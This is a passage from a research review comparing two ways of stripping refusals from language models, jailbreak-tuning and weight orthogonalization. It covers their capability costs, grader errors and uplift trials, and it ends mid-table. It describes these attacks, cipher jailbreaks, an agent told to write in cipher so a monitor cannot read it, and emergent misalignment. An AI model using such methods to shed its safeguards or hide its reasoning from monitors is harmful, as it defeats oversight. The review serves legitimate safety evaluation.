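Training settings are the best-supported explanation. Halloran used the same jailbreak-tuning settings for all six models but fitted weight orthogonalization to each one, computing several candidate directions and testing them on a separate set of requests before choosing one.

Hossain and colleagues give direct evidence that the choice of settings matters. They found some settings that made models very harmful within the 10% limit and others that ruined them. The malicious attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a close relative of Halloran's Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 0.76 with StrongREJECT's small fine-tuned grader, which Halloran also used. Halloran reports a refusal rate of 24.9% for the jailbreak-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. If that rate is 1 minus the average score, as seems likely, the model scored about 0.75. Halloran's version seems to have lost more ability without becoming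 any more harmful.

By the same reasoning, the orthogonalized Llama-3.1-8B scored about 0.90. The comparison is rough, because the models differ and 0.76 is an average over several attacks of varying strength. Still, it is no reason to think that better settings would put jailbreak-tuning ahead of weight orthogonalization on this model. Searching for better settings would probably reduce the damage Halloran measured, but whether the damage would fall to the level of weight orthogonalization is conjecture.

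The unrelated training data is a weaker explanation than it first appears. Book passages made up 98% of Halloran's data, whereas Hossain and colleagues used only harmful examples for jailbreak-tuning. But Murphy and colleagues used the same proportion of book text on OpenAI's models, and three of the four models kept their MMLU accuracy. Hossain and colleagues also fine-tuned models on book text alone and report minimal loss of ability, though only after discarding the attempts with the largest losses.

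It could still do so in combination with other choices. Halloran made more passes through the data than Murphy and colleagues, and OpenAI's service may train more gently than Halloran did. Book text could also harm instruction-following without harming knowledge. Hossain and colleagues read ten answers from each of several models before and after plain harmful fine-tuning. They found that Llama models without instruction training often continued the user's request instead of answering it, and did this less after training on requests with answers. Training on passages with continuations might have the opposite effect. This is a guess, because nobody has tested it by changing only the filler and measuring instruction-following.

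A larger model might learn to comply with less damage to its other knowledge, but the evidence for this is poor. OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of its models, and only one of the two mini models lost accuracy. Of Halloran's six models, the two with 14 billion parameters lost about twice the share of their MMLU accuracy that the two with 4 billion lost. The models in TamperBench's main test had at most 8 billion parameters, yet jailbreak-tuning made them highly harmful within the limit, so small size alone can't explain Halloran's losses.

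Hossain and colleagues also ran preliminary tests on larger models, with 30 attempts per attack. Qwen3-32B scored 0.88 after jailbreak-tuning and 0.86 after plain harmful fine-tuning. Qwen3-8B scored 0.89 and 0.81. Larger open-weight models are vulnerable too, but these scores don't show whether they lose less ability than smaller models when attacked.

The last possible explanation is that Halloran left the trigger out of the test requests. In an exploratory experiment on GPT-4, Murphy and colleagues queried a jailbreak-tuned model without its trigger and found that the training had little effect on its answers to harmful requests. Refusals fell sharply in most of Halloran's jailbreak-tuned models, so if every test request lacked the trigger, these models behaved quite differently from GPT-4.

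A missing trigger is unlikely to explain the lower MMLU scores, because safety training doesn't teach models to refuse ordinary knowledge questions. Triggers are also unlikely to lower accuracy much in general, since Murphy and colleagues' models kept their accuracy with triggers in the prompt. The disagreement about knowledge more likely comes from how the researchers trained the models than from how they queried them.

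## Tests on questions with known answers

Few people can judge whether an answer to a dangerous request is correct, so several groups have tested attacks on questions with known answers. In these tests, most models kept almost all of their ability after weight orthogonalization, while plain harmful fine-tuning made their written answers worse. Jailbreak prompts reduced a model's accuracy by anywhere from 0% to 92%. None of the studies included jailbreak-tuning, so they offer only indirect evidence about it.

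### Orthogonalized and fine-tuned models from small to large

Dombrowski and colleagues compared weight orthogonalization with plain harmful fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. They measured compliance and accuracy on WMDP. To measure writing quality, they asked the models 100 open-ended trivia questions and had Claude 3.5 Haiku grade the answers.

The table gives compliance with requests about biological weapons and the quality of the trivia answers, both in percent.

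| Model | Compliance, original | Compliance, fine-tuned | Compliance, orthogonalized | Quality, original | Quality, fine-tuned | Quality, orthogonalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2 | 58 | 67 | 80 | 58 | 81 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 | 70 | 85 | 89 | 74 | 87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 73 | 98 | 93 | 70 | 92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18 | 78 | 99 | 97 | 84 | 98 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3 | 80 | – | 97 | 92 | – |
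| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 75 | 79 | 92 | 87 | 69 | 82 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43 | 98 | 99 | 93 | 88 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 20 | 95 | 100 | 95 | 88 | 94 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 21 | 92 | 98 | 97 | 89 | 97 |

Weight orthogonalization led to more compliance than fine-tuning on all nine models tested with both, including another 70-billion-parameter Llama that the table omits. It also led to more compliance with requests about chemical weapons and cyber attacks. Across the nine models, the quality of trivia answers fell by an average of 0.9 points after weight orthogonalization and 13.6 points after fine-tuning. With only 100 questions, a difference of less than about 8 points on a single model could be due to chance, but fine-tuning lowered quality on all nine.

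Neither method removed much knowledge. Accuracy on WMDP's biology questions changed by at most 2 percentage points, except in the smallest Qwen model, which lost 6 points after fine-tuning.

### How much the safety gap grows with size

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the safety gap widens as models grow. In their tests of Llama models on biology questions, which measure capability as compliance times accuracy, the gap is wider for the largest model than for the smallest, but it doesn't widen with every increase in size.

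| Llama model | Capability, fine-tuned | Safety gap, fine-tuned | Capability, orthogonalized | Safety gap, orthogonalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| 3B | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| 8B | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 70B (Llama 3.3) | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| 405B | 0.68 | 0.65 | – | – |

The gap is narrower at 70 billion parameters than at 8 billion because the 70-billion model already complied with 18% of the requests before any attack. In the Qwen family, part of the gap's growth comes from the larger original models refusing more requests. Before any attack, the 32-billion model complied with 20% of requests, while the 1.5-billion model complied with 75% and so had few refusals for an attack to remove. The capability columns, which rise at every step, matter more than the gap to a malicious user choosing between attacked models.

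Greater knowledge is only part of the reason. The orthogonalized Llama model with 70 billion parameters was more accurate than the one with 1 billion (82% versus 56%), but it also complied more often (99% versus 67%), so the attack itself worked better on it. Accuracy and compliance each grew by about half. After a correction for guessing, knowledge accounts for more of the growth, since accuracy above chance rose by over 80%.

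### A weak version of harmful fine-tuning

An attacker could probably have fine-tuned the model more effectively than was done in this comparison. Dombrowski and colleagues trained on only 51 harmful requests, and the answers in their printed examples consist of an agreement to help followed by a request for more details. A model that learned this pattern might give vague answers to both harmful requests and trivia questions, which could explain the lower compliance and quality.

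Another of their experiments suggests that the harmful examples were poor training data. To see whether ordinary use could weaken safety training by accident, they fine-tuned the models on 1,000 safe answers, many of them explicit refusals. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's compliance to 86%, compared with 73% for the harmful examples, and did less damage to its trivia answers. Plain harmful fine-tuning scored high in TamperBench, so better harmful data would probably beat both datasets.

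In *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, a summary of the project, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that their small datasets may not fully reveal what a model can do, and they list jailbreak-based fine-tuning among the attacks they had not implemented. Adding a trigger to the same 51 examples might have raised compliance, but it would hardly have improved the answers, because the model would still have learned to imitate the same replies.

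Weight orthogonalization sometimes failed. In the smallest Qwen model, the researchers found no direction that was clearly linked to refusal and safe to remove. They also couldn't produce a good orthogonalized version of Llama 3.1 405B, so their evidence for this method only covers models up to 72 billion parameters.

### Practical skills after weight orthogonalization

Knowledge and trivia tests may miss damage to practical skills. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* includes coding tests of recent models with up to 32 billion parameters. Most of the edits did little damage, but one variant, adapted to the way Gemma models rescale the output of their layers, lowered Gemma 4 31B's average score on five tests by 21.4 points. The model's score fell by 53 points on one of the coding tests but by only 9.7 on MMLU-Pro.

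An attacker can remove nearly all refusals without such losses. The same study includes edited models that other people had published. One of these, a version of Qwen3.8 27B, refused 1.4% of harmful requests, a tenth as many as the best version made for the study, and its average ability score stayed within a point of the original's.

In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) tested a practical skill that models do refuse to use, adding security flaws to code. They gave three Qwen2.5 coding models 70 secure programs and asked them to add a particular flaw to each. Three analysis tools looked for the flaw, and two of the researchers then examined every program that any tool had flagged. The researchers used a version of weight orthogonalization that removes several directions, and ran each test three times.

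| Model | Programs | Refused, before → after | Flaw added, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Web applications | 0% → 2% | 32% → 25% |
| 3B | Short functions | 7% → 0% | 50% → 48% |
| 7B | Web applications | 73% → 0% | 22% → 90% |
| 7B | Short functions | 5% → 0% | 94% → 89% |
| 14B | Web applications | 100% → 0% | 0% → 88% |
| 14B | Short functions | 100% → 0% | 0% → 97% |

The results for the 7-billion-parameter model are the clearest evidence that the edit preserved the skill. Before the edit, the model succeeded on about 81% of the web applications it did not refuse to change. Afterwards, it attempted every application and succeeded on 90%. The 3-billion-parameter model almost never refused before the edit, so it gained nothing. After the edit, it refused about as rarely as the 14-billion-parameter model but succeeded less than a third as often on the web applications.

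The original 14-billion-parameter model refused every request, so there is no earlier success rate to show whether the edit reduced its skill. The task is also fairly easy. A person who understands the flaw could probably add it by hand, so a 97% success rate doesn't necessarily mean much uplift.

### Teaching models to refuse mathematics and biology

To measure the jailbreak tax, Nikolić and colleagues made Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters refuse questions from WMDP's biology section and from sets of mathematics problems. They gave some models a standing instruction not to answer questions on the subject and fine-tuned others to refuse them.

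Tests before and after the refusal training showed no significant difference in the model's accuracy in other subjects, so if accuracy then fell under a jailbreak, the training was unlikely to be the cause.

Artificial refusals may differ from real ones, so Nikolić and colleagues also created a test that relied on Claude 3.5 Haiku's own safety training. They had GPT-4o rewrite school math problems to mention weapons or crimes without changing the numbers or the solution, and named the rewritten problems EvilMath. Haiku refused 93% of them.

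A wrong answer to an EvilMath problem can have causes other than the jailbreak. GPT-4o might have garbled the problem when rewriting it, or the strange subject matter might have made it harder for Haiku. To control for this, the researchers had each problem rewritten again with harmless but equally unexpected content, such as mythical creatures and magic potions, and called this set UnicornMath. They kept an EvilMath problem only if Haiku could solve its UnicornMath counterpart, and used UnicornMath as the baseline for measuring losses.

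The paper gives Haiku's accuracy on UnicornMath as 56.5%, although the filter should have left mostly problems that Haiku could solve. The figure may be for the unfiltered set.

The attacks that reduced accuracy most used another model to rewrite the request repeatedly until the target answered. On EvilMath, two attacks of this kind got answers from Haiku more than 99% of the time, and jailbreaks lowered its accuracy by up to 26%. Llama's losses were much larger. One rewriting attack cut the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school mathematics by 91%, from 93.9% to about 8%. The largest loss in the study was 92%.

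Accuracy losses weren't consistently larger on harder problems. The same rewriting attack removed more than 80% of the model's accuracy on the hardest competition problems, a slightly smaller share than on school mathematics. The type of question mattered more. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 79.2% on the four-option biology questions without an attack, so even an attack that reduced it to guessing would remove only about 68% of its accuracy.

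A jailbreak that fills the prompt with examples of answered questions largely preserved accuracy, though with one type of refusal it got answers to fewer than 20% of the biology questions. Fine-tuning also preserved most of the accuracy in both subjects.

### Why the fine-tuning result is favourable

Nikolić and colleagues fine-tuned the models on ordinary questions from the refused subject, paired with correct answers. This gave the models practice at the skill the test measured, so any improvement could have hidden damage from the training. An attacker rarely has verified answers to harmful requests, and a model trained on vague or wrong answers may learn to give similar ones.

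The refusals were also recent and covered only one subject, so they may have been easier to undo than a developer's safety training. The experiment is good evidence that fine-tuning doesn't have to damage a model, but weaker evidence about jailbreak-tuning, which may use poor answers and large amounts of unrelated filler.

### Jailbreaks on stronger models

Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic tested their 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers, on multiple-choice questions from five benchmarks of scientific knowledge and reasoning. They chose these benchmarks as a stand-in for harmful biological ability. The questions were harmless, so a lower score mainly reflects the difficulty of working through the jailbreak. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best score, as a determined attacker might.

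The table gives the share of original accuracy that each model lost on average. WMDP's biology questions mostly test recall, while GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, requires much more reasoning.

| Model | Mean loss, five benchmarks | Loss on WMDP biology | Loss on GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 33.1% | 33.0% | 39.5% |
| Sonnet 4 | 24.3% | 13.7% | 26.8% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 18.6% | 10.0% | 23.7% |
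| Opus 4.5 | 11.8% | 6.9% | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 11.4% | 5.9% | 17.5% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 7.7% | 2.3% | 5.5% |

Most of the remaining loss at maximum thinking comes from questions about molecular cloning. Opus 4.6 lost 24.5% of its accuracy on that benchmark, compared with an average of 3.5% on the other four. Even a jailbreak that reliably gets past the separate filters around these models can leave their accuracy almost intact.

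Much of the improvement comes from a better ability to read ciphers. Zhu and colleagues found that successful decoding was strongly associated with correct answers to the GPQA questions. Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't. From Sonnet 4 onward, jailbreaks without ciphers generally reduced performance only slightly.

On average across all the models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on WMDP biology. Zhu and colleagues suggest that working through a jailbreak may use some of the limited capacity a model needs for reasoning, and that small mistakes may then build up over several steps. They didn't test this explanation, and the benchmarks also differ in other ways, such as subject and length.

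A preliminary experiment found much larger losses on longer tasks. The researchers tested a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 on 30 open-ended biology tasks, letting it search the web and delegate work to other agents. Without a jailbreak, it scored 58.6%. Nine jailbreaks lowered the score by 40% on average, to about 35%. The losses ranged from 1.7% to 75.6%.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the agent's ability a skilled attacker would lose. For the cipher jailbreaks, the researchers told the agent to write its working and its instructions to other agents in cipher, so that a monitor couldn't read them directly. The agent complied only part of the time. Keeping everything in cipher might have reduced its ability more, while a jailbreak designed for agents might have reduced it less.

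### Why the studies disagree about model size

Nikolić and colleagues found that jailbreaks reduced the performance of the largest Llama model about as much as that of the smallest, whereas Zhu and colleagues found that the loss shrank steadily as models improved. The loss may start to shrink only in models stronger than the largest one that Nikolić and colleagues tested, Llama 3.1 405B. Without an attack, that model scored 82.8% on WMDP's biology questions, close to the 82.2% scored by Haiku 4.5, the weakest model that Zhu and colleagues tested. This comparison is rough, because the researchers used different prompts and one knowledge test is a crude measure of ability.

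The studies also used different kinds of jailbreak. When another model rewrites a request, it can distort the question or leave out information needed to solve it, which even a stronger target model can't recover. In some of their attacks, Nikolić and colleagues told the rewriting model not to change the question, but this may not always have worked. Zhu and colleagues used jailbreaks with fixed templates, which either kept the question intact or encoded it in a way that a capable model could reverse.

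The disagreement is also smaller than the headline figures make it look, because 92% is the worst result from any attack, while 33.1% and 7.7% are averages over 28 jailbreaks. Zhu and colleagues searched for the best way to ask each question, which may have reduced the losses further.

### Changing the weights compared with changing the prompt

In models of modest ability, weight orthogonalization seems to reduce accuracy much less than a typical jailbreak does. The average jailbreak lowered Haiku 4.5's accuracy on WMDP biology by 27 percentage points, while weight orthogonalization lowered it by at most 2 points in the models that Dombrowski and colleagues tested. These are different models, but the gap is large. An attacker who finds one of the better jailbreaks would lose less accuracy than with the average one, and could use it without access to the weights.

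The advantage of changing the weights shrinks for the strongest models, at least on short questions. With maximum thinking, the average jailbreak lowered Opus 4.6's score on WMDP biology by only about 2 points. Changing the weights might still help a great deal on long tasks, since the average jailbreak cut the helpful-only model's score on the agent tasks by two-fifths.

Jailbreak-tuning could lower accuracy in both ways, though a short trigger in plain language probably adds little to the loss. Zhu and colleagues found that jailbreaks which added more text tended to lower accuracy more. A cipher would probably lower it more than a plain-language trigger, especially for a weak model, and this fits the poor answers that Murphy and colleagues got from GPT-4 after training it with one. But jailbreak-tuning gives a model practice with its trigger, which might reduce the loss even with a cipher.

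### Whether losses in small models carry over to strong ones

Plain harmful fine-tuning tends to reduce answer quality less in larger models, but the loss doesn't disappear. In the Llama family, trivia scores fell by 22 points at 1 billion parameters, 23 at 8 billion, 13 at 70 billion and 5 at 405 billion. The smaller loss at 405 billion may partly reflect a different training setup, which the researchers needed to fit that model onto their hardware. In the Qwen family, scores fell by 18 points at 1.5 billion parameters and by 5 to 8 points from 7 billion upward.

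Halloran's six models had between 4 and 14 billion parameters, so the losses after jailbreak-tuning might have been smaller in larger models. That would shrink weight orthogonalization's advantage but not necessarily reverse it, since orthogonalized models lost little at almost any size. The Claude results add little evidence about whether larger models would lose less after jailbreak-tuning. Stronger models lose less under jailbreaks largely because they can decode them, and an altered model has nothing to decode unless its trigger is a cipher.

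The main doubt about weight orthogonalization on strong models is how it affects reasoning. The Llama and Qwen models that Dombrowski and colleagues tested don't write out a chain of thought before answering by default, and *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* ran its models with reasoning switched off. Halloran found that weight orthogonalization caused larger losses in reasoning models than in instruction-tuned ones. An edit that seems to do little damage on short answers could therefore do more in a strong model that reasons at length.

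## False and empty answers

A model that doesn't refuse can still give a false or useless answer. Weight orthogonalization makes models slightly more likely to endorse popular misconceptions, and jailbreak-tuning seems to have a larger effect. Neither result measures how often altered models get details wrong in harmful answers, which matters more to a malicious user. Common automated graders miss many of these errors, so existing comparisons of the two methods provide little evidence about how often they occur.

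### Three kinds of false answer

A model can repeat a common misconception, contradict a text in its prompt, or invent details in a harmful answer. Halloran tested for misconceptions with TruthfulQA and for contradictions with TofuEval, but neither test covers invented details.

| Failure | Harmless example | Test | How a user could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a misconception | The model claims that people use only a tenth of their brains | TruthfulQA | By looking it up |
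| Contradicting a supplied text | A summary of a meeting includes a vote that never took place | TofuEval | By reading the text |
| Inventing details | Instructions for repairing a boiler give the wrong pressure | Neither | By knowing the subject or trying the instructions |

A model can fail in one of these ways without failing in the others. For example, it may summarize a council meeting badly but still know a lot of chemistry.

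*"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2024) argues that many apparent jailbreaks are hallucinations, meaning fluent output that is wrong or incoherent. In one example, the request was for a specific figure in a dangerous procedure. One answer gave no figure and another gave a wrong one, but a search for refusal phrases counted both as successful jailbreaks.

### Why invented details matter most to a novice

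Some mistakes in a procedure matter much more than others. In chemistry, for example, a temperature a few degrees off may make a reaction slightly less effective, while the wrong solvent can destroy the product (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026, *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*). An expert may recognize and correct the serious mistake, but a novice can't tell which details to doubt. A confident wrong answer may therefore be worse for a novice than a refusal, because the novice acts on it.

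Suppose, with invented figures, that a procedure has ten steps and any uncorrected mistake ruins it. The novice notices no mistakes and the expert corrects 80% of them.

| Person | Chance of success if the model gets each step right 95% of the time | Chance of success if it gets each step right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 60% | 35% |
| Expert | 90% | 82% |

If an attack lowers the model's accuracy by 5 points per step, the novice loses 25 points and the expert loses less than 10. Whether a method damages the model could therefore matter much more to novices than to experts, who also need less help to begin with.

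The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that nobody learns from failure. In programming, a novice can often run the code, paste the error message back and ask for a correction. A failed chemical or biological procedure may reveal little about which step was wrong, so the model's accuracy probably matters most there.

### Answers with nothing usable in them

An empty answer is less likely to mislead a user than a false one, because even a novice can often see that it contains no instructions and ask again. It can still mislead a researcher who relies on an automated grader. *GuidedBench* (2025) describes several types of answer that graders wrongly counted as harmful. In some, the model agrees to help and then refuses. In others, it rephrases the request, misinterprets it, or gives advice that leaves out every important step.

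Arditi and colleagues report one such misunderstanding. They asked an orthogonalized Gemma 7B for a bomb-making tutorial, and it wrote fluent instructions for something closer to a bath bomb. The answer contained no refusal phrase, and a safety classifier correctly labeled it harmless.

The researchers also used Llama 3 8B to compare how often a model gives a harmless answer without refusing after its refusal direction is removed and after plain harmful fine-tuning. With the direction removed, only 1% of the answers contained a refusal phrase, but the classifier rated 15% harmless. After fine-tuning, the figures were 0% and 8%. Fine-tuning did slightly better, but if the researchers used 100 requests, as in their main tests, the 7-point gap could be due to chance. They had also used the same classifier to select the fine-tuning data, keeping only answers it rated harmful, so the fine-tuned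 model was trained on the kind of answer that the classifier counts as harmful.

Graders also make more mistakes on some models than on others. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) checked the HarmBench grader by hand and found a false-positive rate of 1% for GPT-4o but 43% for a model hardened against jailbreaks. In some of the false positives, the model asked what the user wanted and provided nothing harmful. The models fine-tuned by Dombrowski and colleagues could cause the same grading error, because the training answers printed in their paper also ask for details.

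Error rates that vary this much between models could distort any comparison of jailbreak-tuning with weight orthogonalization.

### Truthfulness after weight orthogonalization

The best evidence on misconceptions comes from Arditi and colleagues, who ran TruthfulQA on all 13 of their models before and after weight orthogonalization. Accuracy fell in every model, by 3.2 points on average, close to the 3.6-point drop Halloran found in six other models.

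| Model family | Fall in TruthfulQA accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Qwen | 4.6 (1.8B), 3.7 (7B), 2.5 (14B), 1.4 (72B) |
| Yi | 5.9 (6B), 3.5 (34B) |
| Gemma | 5.4 (2B), 2.4 (7B) |
| Llama 2 | 3.7 (7B), 1.4 (13B), 1.0 (70B) |
| Llama 3 | 3.4 (8B), 2.3 (70B) |

Within each family, larger models had a smaller drop. None of the 13 models lost more than 2 points on MMLU, so the edit doesn't seem to have erased much general knowledge.

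Arditi and colleagues suggest that TruthfulQA's questions, which cover misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, are close to subjects that models are trained to refuse. Their example is a question about why the government hides the truth that UFOs are alien ships. The original Llama 3 8B rejected the premise. The orthogonalized version acknowledged that there was no definitive proof, but then listed reasons a government might conceal the truth.

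If this explanation is right, the edited models have as much knowledge as before but are more likely to accept a false premise. That could still hinder a novice, who might describe a mistaken plan and get help with it instead of a correction. The explanation doesn't imply that the models make up more details when a request contains no false premise.

Reasoning models may be different. In experiments by Yamaguchi and colleagues, removing a refusal direction also lowered these models' scores on harmless reasoning tests. Models altered this way could also make more mistakes in a long harmful procedure, but the researchers didn't test this.

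### Truthfulness after fine-tuning

Arditi and colleagues note that Yang and others (2023) reported a similar fall in TruthfulQA accuracy after fine-tuning away a model's safety training. Removing refusals may therefore cause some of the fall, whatever the method. This could explain part of the rise in false answers that Halloran measured after jailbreak-tuning, but probably not all of it, since weight orthogonalization led to a much smaller rise in the same models.

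Betley and colleagues also ran TruthfulQA on jailbreak-tuned models in their 2025 work on emergent misalignment. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects too. According to Halloran, Betley and colleagues didn't compare the jailbreak-tuned models with the originals. If so, their results can't show whether jailbreak-tuning made the models less truthful.

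A jailbreak-tuned model won't necessarily mislead its user. Emergent misalignment could produce false answers, because a model that gives harmful advice to ordinary users might also give bad advice to a malicious one. But complying with harmful requests and becoming broadly misaligned seem to be largely separate. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei et al., 2026) found that disabling the weights most responsible for harmful answers only occasionally reduced emergent misalignment.

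Fine-tuning might also teach a model to make up details. If the training answers contain precise quantities that the model never learned, training still makes it more likely to produce them, and it may pick up a general habit of giving precise quantities even when it hasn't learned the right ones. Weight orthogonalization can't teach this habit because it doesn't train the model on any answers. This is a reason to expect more invented details after jailbreak-tuning, but it is conjecture, and Halloran's two tests can't confirm it.

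### Answers with the form of harm but no substance

Orgad and colleagues' main experiment concerns what a model needs in order to write a harmful answer once it has stopped refusing. They studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters:

1. They collected harmful answers from a jailbroken version of each model.
2. They estimated how much each weight contributed to those answers and excluded the weights that mattered most for ordinary tasks.
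3. They set the remaining top contributors to zero, a procedure called pruning. This affected at most about one weight in 100,000.

The pruned models gave far fewer harmful answers, even when the researchers disabled refusal and supplied the opening words of a compliant answer. With the best settings that lowered accuracy on trivia questions by no more than 5 points, StrongREJECT scores fell by 82% to 95%. The models often wrote incoherent text instead. They could still recognize harmful requests and explain the harm, so writing a harmful answer seems to depend partly on weights that those abilities don't require.

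Weight orthogonalization targets refusal, not these weights. That may help explain why orthogonalized models can give substantial answers, but Orgad and colleagues removed refusals by pruning and didn't test orthogonalization.

The researchers then fine-tuned the pruned models on a small set of harmful examples. Much of the ability came back, but some answers had only the form of a harmful answer, with numbered steps and the right vocabulary but nothing a person could act on. A language model rated how useful each answer would be to a malicious user, from 1 to 10. Fine-tuning without pruning gave a median of 9 for all three models. After pruning and fine-tuning, many more answers scored between 1 and 4.

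StrongREJECT scores often didn't reflect the difference between useful and useless answers. When asked for a tool that generates fake reviews, an unpruned model described the tool's design in detail and scored 0.95. A pruned model gave the tool a name and a one-sentence description, and scored 0.81. In another pair, the pruned model condemned what the user wanted it to praise, yet scored 0.47, higher than the 0.36 for the answer that complied.

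These hollow answers apply to jailbreak-tuning only by analogy, because an attacker has no reason to prune a model first. They show that fine-tuning can teach a model the form of a harmful answer even when the model has lost some of its ability to supply the content. The high ratings for unpruned models suggest that they usually give useful answers after harmful fine-tuning, but the judge was a language model and could have missed factual errors.

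In another experiment, closer to weight orthogonalization, the researchers removed refusals with two pruning methods, one of which removed 2,600 times as many weights as the other. After the more aggressive method, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct still wrote fluently but gave false explanations of why requests were harmful. For example, it objected to a request about pirating software because "pirate software" might mean games about pirates. The quality of its explanations fell from 5.0 to 2.4 on a five-point scale, while its accuracy on trivia fell only from 69% to 64%. After the gentler method, its explanations scored 3.7 and its trivia accuracy was still 69%.

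Removing refusals can therefore damage a model's reasoning about harmful subjects more than a general-knowledge test shows. This too is only an analogy, because setting weights to zero is different from removing a direction, and a model that can't explain why a request is harmful may still be able to carry it out.

### Keyword rubrics and comparison with reference answers

To catch invented details, a grader has to check the content of an answer. In work presented at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, Kaunismaa and colleagues compared two ways of doing this on requests about chemical weapons.

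The simpler way is a keyword rubric. The researchers generated many good answers with a helpful-only version of Claude and listed the technical terms and quantities that appeared often. A new answer's score is the number of these it contains.

The alternative, called anchored comparison, uses a few complete reference answers from strong models. A language model identifies three or four goals that all the reference answers share. Another model then compares the answer being scored with each reference, goal by goal, on accuracy, detail and whether the steps make sense together. The result is a score from 0 to 8, where 4 means the answer is as good as the references. The references don't have to be completely correct, because they serve only as a fixed standard.

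To check both methods, chemical weapons experts chose the answer more likely to work in each of 120 pairs. In a separate test, the researchers had a language model plant realistic mistakes in good answers and measured how often each method lowered the score.

| Grading method | Agreement with experts | Planted mistakes caught |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the longer answer | 72% | Not tested |
| Keyword rubric | 75% | 10.5% |
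| Comparison with reference answers | 88% | 50.9% |

Guessing would match the experts' choices half the time. With 120 pairs, the keyword rubric's 3-point lead over choosing the longer answer could easily be due to chance. Comparing answers with reference answers worked much better, but still missed about half of the planted mistakes.

The rubric also gives higher scores to answers that resemble its source. Kaunismaa and colleagues applied both methods to harmless procedures from a chemistry journal that has experts vet each one. The published procedures and the answers from the weaker Llama 3.3 70B each contained about 40% of the keywords, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers contained 82%. Anchored comparison ranked the published procedures first, with 4.6 points to Claude's 2.6 and Llama's 0.8.

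The 88% agreement rate may overstate how well the grader would compare jailbreak-tuning with weight orthogonalization. The pairs came from models of varying ability, so some were probably easy to rank. Two altered versions of the same model might differ only in a few details, which the grader often misses. Length could also distort the result, since anchored comparison rates longer answers as more detailed. Kaunismaa and colleagues controlled for length in their experiments, and a comparison involving jailbreak-tuned models would need to do the same because training can change how much a model writes.

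### Why grading needs experts

A grader needs a standard to judge answers against. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) points out that writing reference answers by hand is slow and that language models are likely to refuse to write them. A model without refusals would write them, but its references could contain the same errors the grader should catch. Anchored comparison tolerates some errors in the references, but only because the judging model uses its own knowledge of chemistry, and that model can also make false claims.

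Mei and colleagues therefore asked human experts to write reference answers for questions about chemical and biological weapons and drugs. For cyber attacks, they ran the code in an isolated environment to see whether it worked. Their grader, BabyBLUE, applies further checks to the answers that HarmBench classifies as harmful. Where it has no reference answer, it relies on the knowledge stored in an uncensored language model.

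Experts then reviewed 200 answers and judged 90 of them to be genuinely harmful.

| Grader | Answers counted as harmful | Wrongly counted | Harmful answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 110 | 40 (36%) | 20 |
| BabyBLUE | 79 | 11 (14%) | 22 |

The extra checks removed most of the false positives and missed only two more harmful answers. The test somewhat favours BabyBLUE, because half the answers came from a dataset that BabyBLUE's developers built around hard-to-detect errors.

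Experts can also misjudge answers. Kaunismaa and colleagues' experts chose the answer they thought more likely to work, but nobody carried out the procedures, so a mistake that looked plausible to an expert would count as correct. The harmless journal procedures partly avoid this problem because experts have already vetted them, but a grader that does well on ordinary chemistry may still do worse on weapons.

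### Why the tests cannot be fully published

Expert-written answers to dangerous questions could serve as instructions, and publishing the planted mistakes with corrections would show a novice which details matter most. If the grader reliably found mistakes in harmful answers, an attacker could also use it to correct the output of a jailbreak-tuned or orthogonalized model.

Mei and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset and methods could help people develop better jailbreaks. Their ethics statement describes a limited release that covers the evaluation method but not specific ways to attack models.

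Results are harder to check when researchers keep the questions, answers and references secret, because outsiders can't tell whether a grader favoured one method's style or missed its typical mistakes. Researchers can publish the grading procedure, its error rates and its results on harmless material, but only people with access to the harmful answers can check the grades.

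## Trials with people, agent tests and recorded misuse

No published trial appears to have compared how well people do at a harmful task with a jailbreak-tuned model and with an orthogonalized one. Trials of other models suggest that people get much less help from a model than its test scores imply, so a small difference in scores between two altered models might not matter much in practice. An attacker's choice of method also depends on access, because weight orthogonalization requires the weights, while jailbreak-tuning can sometimes be used on a stronger closed model.

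### Novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of laboratory work. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The trial ran for eight weeks in summer 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants had laboratory safety training but no instruction in how to do the work.

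Five tasks covered skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was whether a person completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
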